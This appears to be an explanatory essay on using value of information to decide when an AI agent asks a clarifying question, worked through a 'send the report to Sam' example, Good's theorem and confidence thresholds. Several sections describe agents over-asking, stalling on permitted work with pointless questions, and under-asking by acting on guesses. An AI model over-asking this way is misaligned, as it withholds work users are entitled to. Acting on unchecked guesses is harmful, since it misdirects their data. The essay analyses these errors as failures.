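# Value of information as a test for when to ask a clarifying question

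## The choice between asking and acting

An AI agent, in the sense used here, is a program in which a large language model picks each step, such as searching a folder or sending a message, and the software carries it out. The requests it receives are usually incomplete. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "book a flight to London", which leaves out the budget, the departure time and the traveller's tolerance for layovers. A more capable model would still lack these details, because only the user knows them. Agents therefore constantly have to choose between guessing and asking a clarifying question, which takes some of the user's time but lets the agent learn what the user wants before carrying out the request.

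An ask gate is a rule for deciding, before each step, whether the agent should ask a question or act. One such rule comes from decision theory, which assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and averages those numbers by probability to get an expected utility. The value of information (VoI) of a question is the expected utility of acting after the answer minus the expected utility of acting now. If taking the user's time would lose more utility than the VoI, the agent should act without asking.

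### One request, two readings

Suppose a user types "Send the report to Sam" and has two colleagues named Sam Lee and Sam Patel. The agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to Lee and 0.2 to Patel, based on past correspondence. Sending the report to the right Sam is worth 10, and sending it to the wrong one is worth 0. Asking a question subtracts 1 from that value because it interrupts the user and causes a wait. The user knows the answer and will give it truthfully, and nobody can recall the report once it is sent.

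These few numbers make up a complete decision problem, of a kind statisticians worked out long before AI agents existed. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) asked when a business should pay for more data before committing to a decision, and they listed six things the decision maker has to specify. All six apply to the request about Sam.

| Raiffa and Schlaifer's term | What it means for an agent | In the example |
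|---|---|---|
| Terminal acts | What the agent could finally do | Send to Lee, or send to Patel |
| States | What the agent does not know | The user means Lee, or means Patel |
| Experiments | Ways of finding out | Ask "Which Sam?", or ask nothing |
| Outcomes | What might come back | "Lee", or "Patel" |
| Utility | How good each combination is | 10 or 0, less 1 if the agent asked |
| Probabilities | How likely each state and answer is | 0.8 and 0.2, with a truthful answer |

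Raiffa and Schlaifer call acting at once the "null" experiment, which uses no resources and yields no information, so asking and acting become options in the same decision.

The states in the second row are a person's intentions, where a statistician would more often have a defect rate or a drug's cure rate, but the mathematics is the same. More importantly, the list of states has to exist before any calculation starts. Raiffa and Schlaifer say that the decision maker first uses intuition to narrow the field to a set of reasonable contenders, and only then begins formal analysis. If an agent's address book search finds Sam Lee but misses Sam Patel, the agent will put probability 1 on Lee, and no calculation over that list will prompt it to ask which Sam.

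The outcomes row explains why two questions on the same subject can differ so much in value: a question's value depends only on the answers it is likely to get and what the asker can do with them. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, imagine a user, Terry, who posts on a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system about configuring environment variables. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good reply, since Terry can probably answer it and the answer will probably help. Terry could also answer a question about the make of the wifi card, but the answer would not help solve this problem. Asking whether Terry is running one exact kernel build is on the right subject, but the likely answer is "no" or "I do not know", and either one leaves the helper knowing little more than before.

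The utility row subtracts 1 from 10, which makes sense only if the interruption and the delivery are measured on the same scale. Raiffa and Schlaifer require a common unit whose utility is roughly linear over the relevant range, but they argue that the unit need not be money. A clinic director considering a new drug might count patients cured, both in the trial and among those treated later. For a nuisance with no natural price, Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest asking how much the decision maker would pay to avoid it. In the example, a question cost of 1 means that the user would give up a tenth of the value of a correct delivery to avoid the question.

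Such a number is harder to determine in practice. Dong and colleagues treat it as cognitive load, the time and effort that the dialogue takes from the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one human. A question about one task uses up attention that another may need, while an agent that searches longer for itself uses only its own time. The example leaves all this out and fixes the cost at 1.

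It also leaves out permission. "Shall I send it now?" can be a sensible question even when the agent has no doubt about the recipient, because the answer may change what the agent is allowed to do. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore keeps authorization separate from belief, and holds that a question cannot be worth asking if no answer would change the agent's beliefs, its authorization or the value of any later action. The agent in the example already has permission to send.

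### Belief, expected utility and entropy

The agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible things the user may want, or to the possible states of the world. Write b(θ) for the probability of a possibility θ, and U(θ, a) for the utility of action a if θ is true. The expected utility of the action is then

$$EU(a) = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a).$$

Sending the report to Lee has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and sending it to Patel has an expected utility of 2. If the agent has to act now, it should send the report to Lee. The 8 is an average of the two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The actual utility will be 10 if the report reaches the right person and 0 if it doesn't.

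Entropy is a measure, in bits, of how spread out a belief is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \log_2 b(\theta).$$

Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain, and for a fixed number of possibilities it is highest when all are equally likely. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The belief about Sam has an entropy of −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits.

Only the first formula contains U. If delivery to the right Sam were worth 10,000 instead of 10, the expected utilities would grow a thousandfold, but the entropy would still be 0.72 bits.

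The same request also leaves open whether the report's cover should be blue or green. The agent has no idea which the user prefers, so its belief is 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit. The wrong colour reduces utility by only 0.1, whoever receives the report, while asking about the colour reduces it by 1, like any other question. If the two matters are independent, their entropies add up to 1.72 bits, and the colour accounts for more than half of the total. But guessing the recipient loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 in utility on average, while guessing the colour loses 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a fortieth as much. An agent that tries to resolve the larger uncertainty first will therefore ask about the colour before the recipient.

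### Over-asking and under-asking

An agent that asks about the cover is over-asking, which means asking a question whose answer is worth less to the user than the trouble of answering. Here the trouble counts as a loss of 1, and the answer avoids an average loss of 0.05. One such question is a small annoyance. Over-asking becomes pathological when the rule keeps producing such questions, so that after asking about the colour, the agent asks about the paper weight and then the position of the staple.

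The opposite error is under-asking, which means acting when some available question, or set of questions, had positive net value. The net value of a question is its value of information minus the cost of asking it. An agent that sends the report to Lee straight away is under-asking, since it accepts an average loss of 2 to avoid a cost of 1. The damage can accumulate in longer tasks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. A question at the second step would have settled this.

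Both definitions depend on what the agent believed when it made the choice, not on how things turned out, and they assume that belief was reasonable. An agent that sends to Lee without asking will be right four times in five, but it has under-asked all five times. An agent that asks "Which Sam?" and hears "Lee" would have sent to Lee anyway, but it did not over-ask, because "Patel" was a real possibility and 10 points were at stake.

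Observers can't easily count how often an agent asks needlessly or fails to ask when it should. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions of simulated office work in which every task lacked some piece of information that the agent could ask for. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. They label GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but the rate alone can't establish that, since information was missing from every task. An agent could succeed despite some of the gaps, and only questions about those are good candidates for over-asking. It is easier to show that Gemini 3 Flash asked too little, because the tasks also included gaps that cause failure.

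In *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to clarify, methods that asked about equally often on vague instructions differed substantially in how well they told vague instructions from complete ones. This is another reason to distrust raw frequencies. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this problem with a benchmark that poses each decision as an optimization problem, so a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision. Outside such constructed settings, someone has to estimate how much a missing fact matters.

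### The families of ask gate

The rules now in use fall into a handful of families.

- With no gate at all, the agent never asks and acts on its first reading of the request.
- Under a fixed-round rule, the agent asks a set number of questions and then acts, whatever the answers were.
- With a prompted gate, the designer tells the language model to consider whether it feels sure enough to act, and leaves the choice to it.
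- Under a confidence threshold, the agent asks while the probability of the best option is below a set level.
- Under an entropy gate, the agent asks while entropy is above a set level or, in another version, only if the expected information gain (the expected fall in entropy from hearing the answer) is above a set level.
- Under a strict-improvement rule, the agent asks only if the best question's net value is above zero, or above a stated margin, so that a tie means act.
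- A question cap is a fixed upper limit on the number of questions, whatever their estimated value.
- With a trained gate, the designer writes no explicit rule and trains the model on dialogues that reward questions when they help.

Designers often combine a strict-improvement rule with a cap on the number of questions. Dong and colleagues' algorithm applies the rule at every turn and stops asking once it reaches the cap.

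### Where the idea came from

The entropy gate and the strict-improvement rule come from two different ideas of what information is for. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) applies a measure based on Claude Shannon's work on communication to experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. Raiffa and Schlaifer were concerned with decisions, so they valued data by how much it improved the choice, minus the cost of collecting it. This difference is the "net gain of sampling". Papers on AI agents usually cite Howard (1966) alongside them for the value of information.

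Researchers on user interfaces later took up the theme. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces it through Eric Horvitz's design principles for software that shares the initiative with its user. One principle is to use dialogue to resolve the most important uncertainties, while considering the burden of that dialogue. Rao and Daumé then applied the calculation to clarifying questions in ordinary language. They collected about 77,000 posts from the StackExchange help forums, each with a reader's question and the reply, and trained a neural network to rank ten candidate questions for a post by how much more complete the expected answer would make it. Their system doesn't account for the burden of asking and can't choose to answer straight away, so it can pick the best question without showing whether that question is worth asking.

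Language-model agents made that second judgement urgent, and work on it multiplied in 2025 and 2026. Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), cited by Gulati and colleagues, stay close to Lindley by treating clarification as the design of an experiment. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* summarises work by Suri and colleagues, who assign a value to questions about the settings an agent must fill in when it calls a software tool, and who separate doubt about what the user specified from doubt about the model's own predictions. Dong and colleagues use Raiffa and Schlaifer's net gain almost unchanged, with the user's goals as the unknown state and a penalty for each question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same comparison, and its agent asks only if the estimated value of asking, minus the penalty, is higher than that of acting immediately.

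## What an answer is worth

An agent has to put a value on a question before it hears the answer. It can do this by going through the replies the user might give, working out what it would do after each one, and averaging the results.

### The calculation

Dong and colleagues lay out the calculation for an agent that chooses between asking and committing to an action. In the earlier example of the report for Sam, suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to Lee and 0.2 to Patel. A correct delivery has a utility of 10, asking subtracts 1, and the user answers truthfully.

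1. Find the value of the best action now, V(b), which is the highest expected utility of any action under the current belief b. Sending to Lee is best, so V(b) = 8.
2. Find the probability of each answer. For an answer y to a question q, add up b(θ) × p(y | q, θ) over all possibilities θ, where p(y | q, θ) is the chance that a user who wants θ replies y. Here "Lee" has probability 0.8 and "Patel" has probability 0.2.
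3. Update the belief for each answer with Bayes' rule, b_y(θ) = b(θ) × p(y | q, θ) / p(y | q). After either answer the agent is certain which Sam the user means.
4. Find the value of the best action under each updated belief, V(b_y). It is 10 in both cases.
5. Average those values, weighting each by the probability of its answer: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10.
6. Subtract the value of acting now. The value of information is 10 − 8 = 2.
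7. Subtract the cost of asking. The net value is 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent should ask.

Steps 1 to 6 fit into one formula:

$$VoI(q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid q)\, \max_{a} \sum_{\theta} b_y(\theta)\, U(\theta, a) \;-\; \max_{a} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a).$$

The whole gain in the example comes from the answer "Patel", since that is the only one that makes the agent switch.

Papers use the name "VoI" for different quantities. Dong and colleagues use it in their equations for the difference, 2, but in their pseudocode for what remains after subtracting the cost, which would be 1. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* uses it for the expected value of acting after the answer, which would be 10. Its agent, REVOIR, subtracts the cost and compares the resulting 9 with the 8 for acting now. The choice is the same each time, but VoI figures from different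 papers may not measure the same quantity.

Acting now can be worth more than it first appears if the user can correct a mistake. REVOIR accounts for this by adding the expected reward of acting again after a correction, minus the loss from making the correction. Suppose the user would notice if the report went to the wrong Sam and could redirect it, with a loss of 3 from the delay and embarrassment. Acting now is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4. A truthful answer would add only 0.6, which is less than the loss from asking, so the agent should send the report to Lee and let the user redirect it if needed. The rest of this section again assumes that the report can't be redirected.

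### Perfect and unreliable answers

A truthful answer to "Which Sam?" removes all the agent's doubt about the recipient. Decision theorists call the value of such an answer the expected value of perfect information, and it is an upper bound on the value of any other question about the same matter. An agent that knows the truth can do anything it could do with a vaguer hint, so the hint can't be worth more. In the example the bound is 2, the average loss from guessing.

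The bound is useful because the agent can compute it from the belief and the utilities alone, without thinking of any questions. Guessing the colour of the report's cover loses only 0.05 on average, so the agent can rule out every question about the colour at once.

Real answers are often worth less than the bound. The user may misread the question or tap the wrong name in a hurry. Step 2 can account for these errors because p(y | q, θ) can take values between 0 and 1. Dong and colleagues restrict their agent to yes/no and multiple-choice questions so that the number of possible answers is finite. They then have a language model estimate how likely each answer is under each hypothesis about the user.

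Suppose the reply names the right Sam 90% of the time, whichever Sam that is. The probability of hearing "Lee" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the probability of hearing "Patel" is 0.26. After "Lee", the agent's probability that the user meant Lee rises to 0.72 / 0.74, or about 0.97. After "Patel", its probability for Patel rises only to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, because it previously thought Lee was more likely. It should still follow the reply in both cases.

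The table below splits each action's expected utility by reply. Each entry is 10 times the probability that the user means that Sam and gives that reply.

| | Reply "Lee" | Reply "Patel" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to Lee | 7.2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Send to Patel | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Better action for each reply | 7.2 | 1.8 | 9 |

An agent that acts now has to choose one row, so the best it can get is 8. If it asks first, it can choose a row for each reply and get 9. The answer is therefore worth 1, the same as the cost of asking. The net value is zero, so under a strict-improvement rule the agent acts without asking.

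If the reply is right only 80% of the time, the entries change.

| | Reply "Lee" | Reply "Patel" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to Lee | 6.4 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Send to Patel | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Better action for each reply | 6.4 | 1.6 | 8 |

Now the answer is worth nothing. The agent initially thought Lee was four times as likely as Patel, but the user is four times as likely to reply "Patel" when they mean Patel as when they mean Lee, so that reply leaves the agent at 50/50. Sending to Patel is then as good as sending to Lee but no better, and the agent gains nothing by switching. The answer still reduces the entropy of the agent's beliefs by about 0.18 bits on average, but that reduction doesn't improve the decision.

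When the reply's accuracy r is 80% or more, the agent should follow the reply. The agent is then right with probability r, so the answer is worth 10r − 8, and each percentage point above 80 adds 0.1. Between 20% and 80%, the agent should send the report to Lee whatever the reply, so the answer is worth zero. Below 20%, the replies are wrong so often that the agent could gain by doing the opposite.

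A user who sometimes can't answer reduces the value of asking much less than one who sometimes answers wrongly. Suppose the user tells the truth 80% of the time and otherwise replies "I'm not sure, you choose", whichever Sam the report is for. The agent gets 10 in the first case and the same 8 as without asking in the second, so asking yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 on average. The question is therefore worth 1.6, compared with zero when the same 20% of replies are errors, because the agent knows when it has failed to get an answer. This is a reason to offer "not sure" among the choices, if it stops some users from guessing.

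### Why free information can't lower expected utility

The answer never had negative value in these cases, leaving aside the burden of asking. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds for any agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms finds an earlier form of the theorem in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and a sketch of it in two manuscript pages that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

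The tables already contain the proof. Write f(a, y) for the entry in the row of action a and the column of answer y. Acting now is worth the largest row total, and acting after the answer is worth the sum of the largest entries in each column, so the claim is that

$$\sum_{y} \max_{a} f(a, y) \;\ge\; \max_{a} \sum_{y} f(a, y).$$

Let a* be the action with the largest row total. In every column, the largest entry is at least the entry for a*, since a* is one of the rows. Adding up the columns gives the inequality. An agent that has heard an answer can always ignore it and do what it was going to do anyway, so the answer can't leave it with a worse set of choices.

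*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents* gives the same result through convexity, which shows more clearly when an answer is worth something. On a graph with the probability p that the user means Lee on the horizontal axis, the expected utility of sending to Lee is a straight line that rises from 0 to 10, and that of sending to Patel is a straight line that falls from 10 to 0. The agent chooses the action with the higher expected utility, so the value of acting forms a V with its lowest point at p = 0.5. With p = 0.8, the agent starts on the right arm of the V, at a height of 8.

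An answer moves the agent to a new value of p. Under Bayes' rule, the possible new values, weighted by the probabilities of the answers, average to the original 0.8. A straight line between the two points on the V that the agent could move to gives the expected value of acting after the answer, read at p = 0.8. The line's height above the V at that point is the value of information. The line can't pass below the V because the V is convex, which is an instance of Jensen's inequality.

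A truthful answer moves the agent to p = 0 or p = 1. Both ends of the V have a height of 10, so the line joining them is flat and passes 2 units above the starting point. The 90% reply moves the agent to about 0.31 or 0.97. These points are on opposite arms, and the line joining them passes 1 unit above the starting point. The 80% reply moves the agent to 0.5 or about 0.94. Both points are on the right arm, so the line runs along that arm and leaves no gap above the starting point.

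The value of a free answer is therefore zero exactly when the same action is at least as good as any other after every answer the agent might hear. This covers irrelevant questions, questions whose answer the agent already knows, and the 80% reply. The last case shows why the usual summary of the theorem needs some care. Skyrms writes that an informed decision is strictly better if there is any probability that the information may affect the decision. But an agent that hears "Patel" and is left at 50/50 might toss a coin and send the report to Patel, in which case the information has affected its decision without improving it. A free answer has positive value only if some possible answer would make a different action strictly better than the agent's first choice.

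The theorem holds on average, so a particular answer can still leave the agent expecting less than it did before asking. After a 90% reply of "Patel", the best action is worth about 6.9, down from the 8 the agent expected before it asked. The reply hasn't made the agent worse off, though, because its first plan, sending to Lee, was worth only about 3.1 in this case.

### Ties and the strict-improvement rule

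Good's theorem creates a problem for an agent whose questions are free. If the designer's rule is "ask if the net value is not negative", every question passes, because at zero cost the net value is the value of information, which is never negative. The agent may then over-ask without end, repeating questions about the staple and the weather and never sending the report, even though its calculation is correct.

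Changing the rule to "ask only if the net value is positive" removes the problem. Whatever the weather, no action is better than the agent's first choice, so asking about the weather has zero value and the agent doesn't ask. Dong and colleagues' agent and REVOIR both use this rule.

Some working systems let an agent ask short questions without penalty. In its question-answering experiments, REVOIR penalizes messages by length, with one budget for the words the user is willing to read and another for those the user is willing to write. A message within its budget has no penalty, and the penalty then rises steadily to 1 at twice the budget. One setting allows 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user. "Which Sam?" and the reply "Patel" fit easily within those limits, but so would many pointless exchanges. Only the strict inequality, which requires a question's value to exceed its penalty,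 rules out the irrelevant ones.

When questions have a cost, strictness matters much less, because an irrelevant question has a negative net value and fails under either version of the rule. The two versions disagree only about exact ties, such as the 90% reply with a cost of 1, where asking and acting both have an expected utility of 8. Expected utility gives no reason to prefer either, but acting gets the task finished and spares the user any inconvenience the designer forgot to include in the cost.

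The rule still depends on how the values are calculated. When they are estimates, an irrelevant question may score slightly above zero by chance, so a designer may require a margin before the agent asks. One-step lookahead values each question as if the agent must act right after the answer, so it can assign no value to a question that is useful only together with another.

### What the theorem takes for granted

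In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unqualified claim that informed decisions are always at least as good as uninformed ones "clearly false" and then considers the proof's assumptions. Several of these assumptions can fail for an AI agent.

One assumption of the theorem is that asking changes nothing else about the decision. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Abbott keeps checking that Costello has kept a match dry. Costello says he is sure because he lit it a little while ago, so his test has used up the match. An agent makes the same mistake if it opens a single-use download link to check that it works. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) discuss a person who is deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* when somebody offers to name the murderer. The information costs no money, but it lowers the utility of reading the book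 by spoiling it. They don't count this as an exception to the theorem, because the information was never free in the sense the proof requires. An agent should include such effects when it calculates whether to ask. If it is arranging a surprise party, asking the guest of honour about cake would risk giving away the surprise, which matters far more than the few seconds it takes to reply.

Another premise is that the agent will update correctly. Its possible new beliefs have to average back to the belief it holds now, as Bayes' rule ensures. In the 90% case they do: 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 comes to 0.8. Dong and colleagues, however, get the updated belief without Bayes' rule, by adding the imagined question and answer to the conversation and prompting the language model to estimate the probabilities again. REVOIR, in its question-answering experiments, also has a model rescore every hypothesis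 from scratch after each message. These new estimates need not average back to the old one. Suppose the agent imagines asking whether the user wants a PDF, and the model raises its probability for Lee from 0.8 to 0.9 after both "yes" and "no". The calculated value of the question is then 9 − 8 = 1, although neither answer gives any information about Sam. If the model lowers the probability to 0.7 both times, the calculated value is −1, which would be impossible for an agent that updated by Bayes' rule.

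The answer doesn't have to be certain. The basic proof assumes that the agent learns some fact for sure, but users often say things like "Patel, I think". *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's method of updating, in which an observation makes a proposition more probable without making it certain. Skyrms shows that, roughly, the agent only needs to trust the coming change of belief, so that its present probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) covers evidence in the form of likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If "Patel, I think" is four times as likely from a user who means Patel as from one who doesn't, it counts for as much as the 80% reply.

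The agent also has to use what it learns. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst option available. A software agent is more likely to fail by asking "Which Sam?", receiving the answer and carrying out the plan it had already made. Asking can't raise the expected value of a plan that won't change, so every question has a value of zero for this agent.

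A milder version of this problem affects any agent that can't examine all its possible actions. The proof compares the same list of actions before and after the answer, whereas a language model typically proposes a few candidates and picks the best of them. The new candidates might happen to be poor ones. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents* sets a limit on the damage. Let D be the range that utilities can span, and suppose each candidate has a probability of at least 1 − δ of coming within ε of the best possible action. With K independent candidates, the expected shortfall from the best possible action is at most

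$$\varepsilon + (D - \varepsilon)\,\delta^{K}.$$

If utilities span a range of 10 and each candidate has a 70% chance of coming within 0.1 of the best, an agent with a single candidate could fall short of the best by up to 3.07 on average. A truthful answer is worth only 2, so asking is no longer guaranteed to help, though it still may. With three candidates, the maximum average shortfall drops to about 0.37, so at least 1.63 of the answer's value remains, which is still more than the utility lost by asking. REVOIR generates only one candidate answer in its question-answering experiments, to save computation, so the value of asking there depends on how much the model's single answer improves after the user replies.

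### When the decision theory changes

The remaining exceptions involve agents that follow a different decision theory. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem fails under evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a psychological test predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

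Suppose the test is right 90% of the time. An evidential decision theorist expects $900,000 on average from taking only the opaque box, since doing so is strong evidence that the money is there. Now the experimenter offers a free look inside before the choice. Once the person has seen the contents, their choice gives no further evidence about them, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever is inside. But a person who is going to take both boxes probably has an empty opaque box, and can expect only $101,000. So the evidential decision theorist turns down the free look. The example about Sam doesn't have this structure, because the agent's choice of recipient isn't evidence about which Sam the user meant.

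A case closer to everyday ignorance is an agent who can't settle on a single probability. Bradley and Steele describe two urns, X and Y, with ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn a marble will come from. You may bet on black, winning 3 if right and losing 1 if wrong, or decline to bet.

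Before the coin toss, the probability of black is exactly 0.5, because any surplus of black marbles in one urn is matched by an equal shortage in the other. The bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Then someone offers to tell you for free which urn the toss selected. If you hear "X", the probability of black becomes the proportion of black marbles in X, which could be anything from 0 to 1 because you know nothing about it. The same is true if you hear "Y". Philosophers call this change from a precise probability to a range "dilation". The expected value of the bet now ranges from −1 to 3.

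Your choice now depends on the rule you use when you only have a range. One cautious rule, gamma-maximin, picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. After hearing the urn's name, you would compare −1 for betting with 0 for declining, and decline. You can foresee that learning the urn will lead you to decline and get 0, while staying ignorant will lead you to bet, with an expected value of 1. You would therefore give up as much as 1 to avoid being told. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld published examples of this kind in 2008, and Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, likewise argue that an agent whose uncertainty is a set of probabilities can do better by ignoring information.

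Bradley and Steele explain the result by comparing such an agent to a committee. Mrs Black is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White is sure that they are all in Y. Each has precise probabilities, so by Good's theorem each would gladly learn the urn's name if they could then decide alone. But they have to decide together, and whichever urn the coin picks, one of them will expect the bet to lose. Under gamma-maximin, that is enough for the committee to reject the bet. Both foresee this, so both prefer that the committee not learn the urn's name.

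In reply, they blame the decision rule. They favour a more permissive one, which excludes an option only if every committee member expects it to do worse than some other option. Once the urn's name is known, this rule allows both betting and declining, so nobody can say in advance which the committee will choose. Depending on those later choices, Mrs Black's expected value for learning could be −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5. She expects 1.5 if the committee bets on X and declines on Y, as she would. Paying a small amount δ to stay ignorant is worth 1 − δ to her, which is less than the 1 or 1.5 that learning might bring, so she can't rule out learning.

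The same reasoning works for any problem of this type. The choices that are best according to a given member are always permitted, and by Good's theorem those choices make learning at least as good as not learning, according to that member. Taking free information is therefore always permissible under this rule.

This is weaker than Good's result, because the rule also permits the committee to pay to remain ignorant. Bradley and Steele accept that, and argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can do better. Rules like gamma-maximin that rank every option but give up the standard axiom of independence will sometimes require an agent to pay. (Independence means that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a gamble on A to the same gamble on B.) Someone who thinks it is always irrational to pay to remain ignorant could conclude that beliefs ought to be precise. Bradley and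 Steele treat that as a last resort, since they think there are compelling reasons for some beliefs to be imprecise.

Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want the report for Monday's meeting or Tuesday's. A different Sam runs each meeting, but the agent has no idea which Sam runs which, so the probability that the user means Lee is 0.5. If the agent represents its beliefs as ranges, asks "Which meeting?" and hears "Monday", its belief dilates from 0.5 to anything between 0 and 1. Dong and colleagues' agent and REVOIR both use single probabilities, so their beliefs can't dilate. Such an agent would most naturally stay at 0.5 after hearing "Monday". The question then has a value of zero, and under the strict-improvement rule the agent doesn't ask it, even if asking is free.

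## How stakes and the cost of asking set the threshold

If all mistakes are equally bad and the user answers truthfully, the value-of-information calculation reduces to a confidence threshold. The threshold depends on how bad a mistake is and on the cost of asking.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability of the best option, L the loss from a mistake and c the cost of asking. An agent that acts now makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so it loses (1 − p)L on average. An agent that asks first loses c and then makes no mistake. Asking is better when

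$$(1-p)L > c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

In the request to send a report to Sam, the loss from a wrong delivery (L) is 10 and the cost of asking (c) is 1, so the threshold for acting without asking is 1 − 1/10 = 0.90. The agent's probability for Lee is 0.8, which is below the threshold, so it should ask. The threshold depends only on the ratio c/L, which is the highest chance of a mistake the agent should accept, here 0.1.

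Now suppose the report contains salary data that the wrong Sam must not see, so a mistake loses 100. The threshold rises to 0.99. The table compares the two reports for an agent that is 95% sure the user means Lee.

| | Threshold | Average loss from acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine report, L = 10 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 1 | Act |
| Salary data, L = 100 | 0.99 | 5 | 1 | Ask |

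The belief is the same in both rows, so a rule based only on the belief must treat the two reports the same way and will be wrong about one of them.

With a fixed threshold of 0.90, the agent sends the salary data without asking and accepts an average loss of 5 to avoid the cost of a question, which is 1. With a fixed threshold of 0.99, it asks about the routine report, at a cost of 1, to avoid an average loss of 0.5. A threshold between the two makes both errors, at different values of p. The best compromise is about 0.98, which still wastes up to 0.82 on a single request, or 82% of the cost of a question.

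For trivial matters, the threshold is so low that the agent never asks. Choosing the wrong cover colour loses only 0.1, so the threshold is 1 − 1/0.1 = −9, and no probability is below that. When there are only two options, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so asking is never worthwhile if its cost is at least half the loss from a mistake.

Unreliable answers also lower the threshold. If there are two options and the reply is right with probability a, an agent that follows the reply loses c + (1 − a)L on average, and the threshold becomes a − c/L. If the reply is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 for the routine report, which is why asking and acting tied in the earlier example, and 0.89 for the salary data. Higher stakes move the threshold closer to 0.90 but never past it, because an agent that is already 95% sure of Lee would still send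 to Lee after a 90% reliable reply of "Patel". With a lot at stake, that agent needs to ask a question that gets a more reliable answer, such as a request for the full email address.

The formula no longer applies when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the report criticises Lee's work, so that sending it to Lee by mistake loses 100, while sending it to Patel by mistake loses 10. If the probability that Lee is the intended recipient is 0.85, sending to Lee loses 0.15 × 100 = 15 on average and sending to Patel loses 0.85 × 10 = 8.5. An agent that had to act without asking should therefore send the report to Patel, the less likely recipient. If answers are truthful and the cost of asking is 1, the agent should ask whenever the probability of Lee is between 0.10 and 0.99. It needs to be 99% sure before it sends to Lee, but only 90% sure before it sends to Patel.

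### Chow's reject rule

Engineers found this threshold long before language models existed. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and can decline to name, or "reject", a character. Chow looked for the design with the lowest expected loss, or the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the machine should name the likelier class only if its probability is above 1 − c. This is the threshold derived above with L = 1. When the probability is exactly 1 − c, the machine rejects, but an agent that asks only when asking is strictly better would act.

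The same paper points out that the machine doesn't need exact probabilities. With c = 0.2, it names a class whose probability is above 0.8, whether the figure is 0.88 or 0.96. An agent can therefore manage with rough probabilities except near the threshold. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of rejection, and therefore the threshold, vary from case to case. An agent that handles both routine reports and salary data needs a rule of this kind.

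Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) adds that the error rate can be calculated from how often the machine rejects at each threshold. Suppose that lowering an agent's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 removes ten questions per hundred requests. Each of those ten requests had a 5% to 10% chance of a mistake, so a designer could forecast, without checking any deliveries, that the change should add 0.5 to 1 mistake per hundred requests.

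The forecast's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. In a 1972 paper reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), Fukunaga and Kessell simulated classifiers that estimated their probabilities from samples. They found that such forecasts fell far below the actual error rate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors.

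### Doing nothing, asking and acting

So far the user has always requested something. Software that volunteers its help has a third option: leaving the user alone. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) analyzed this choice for LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that read the user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

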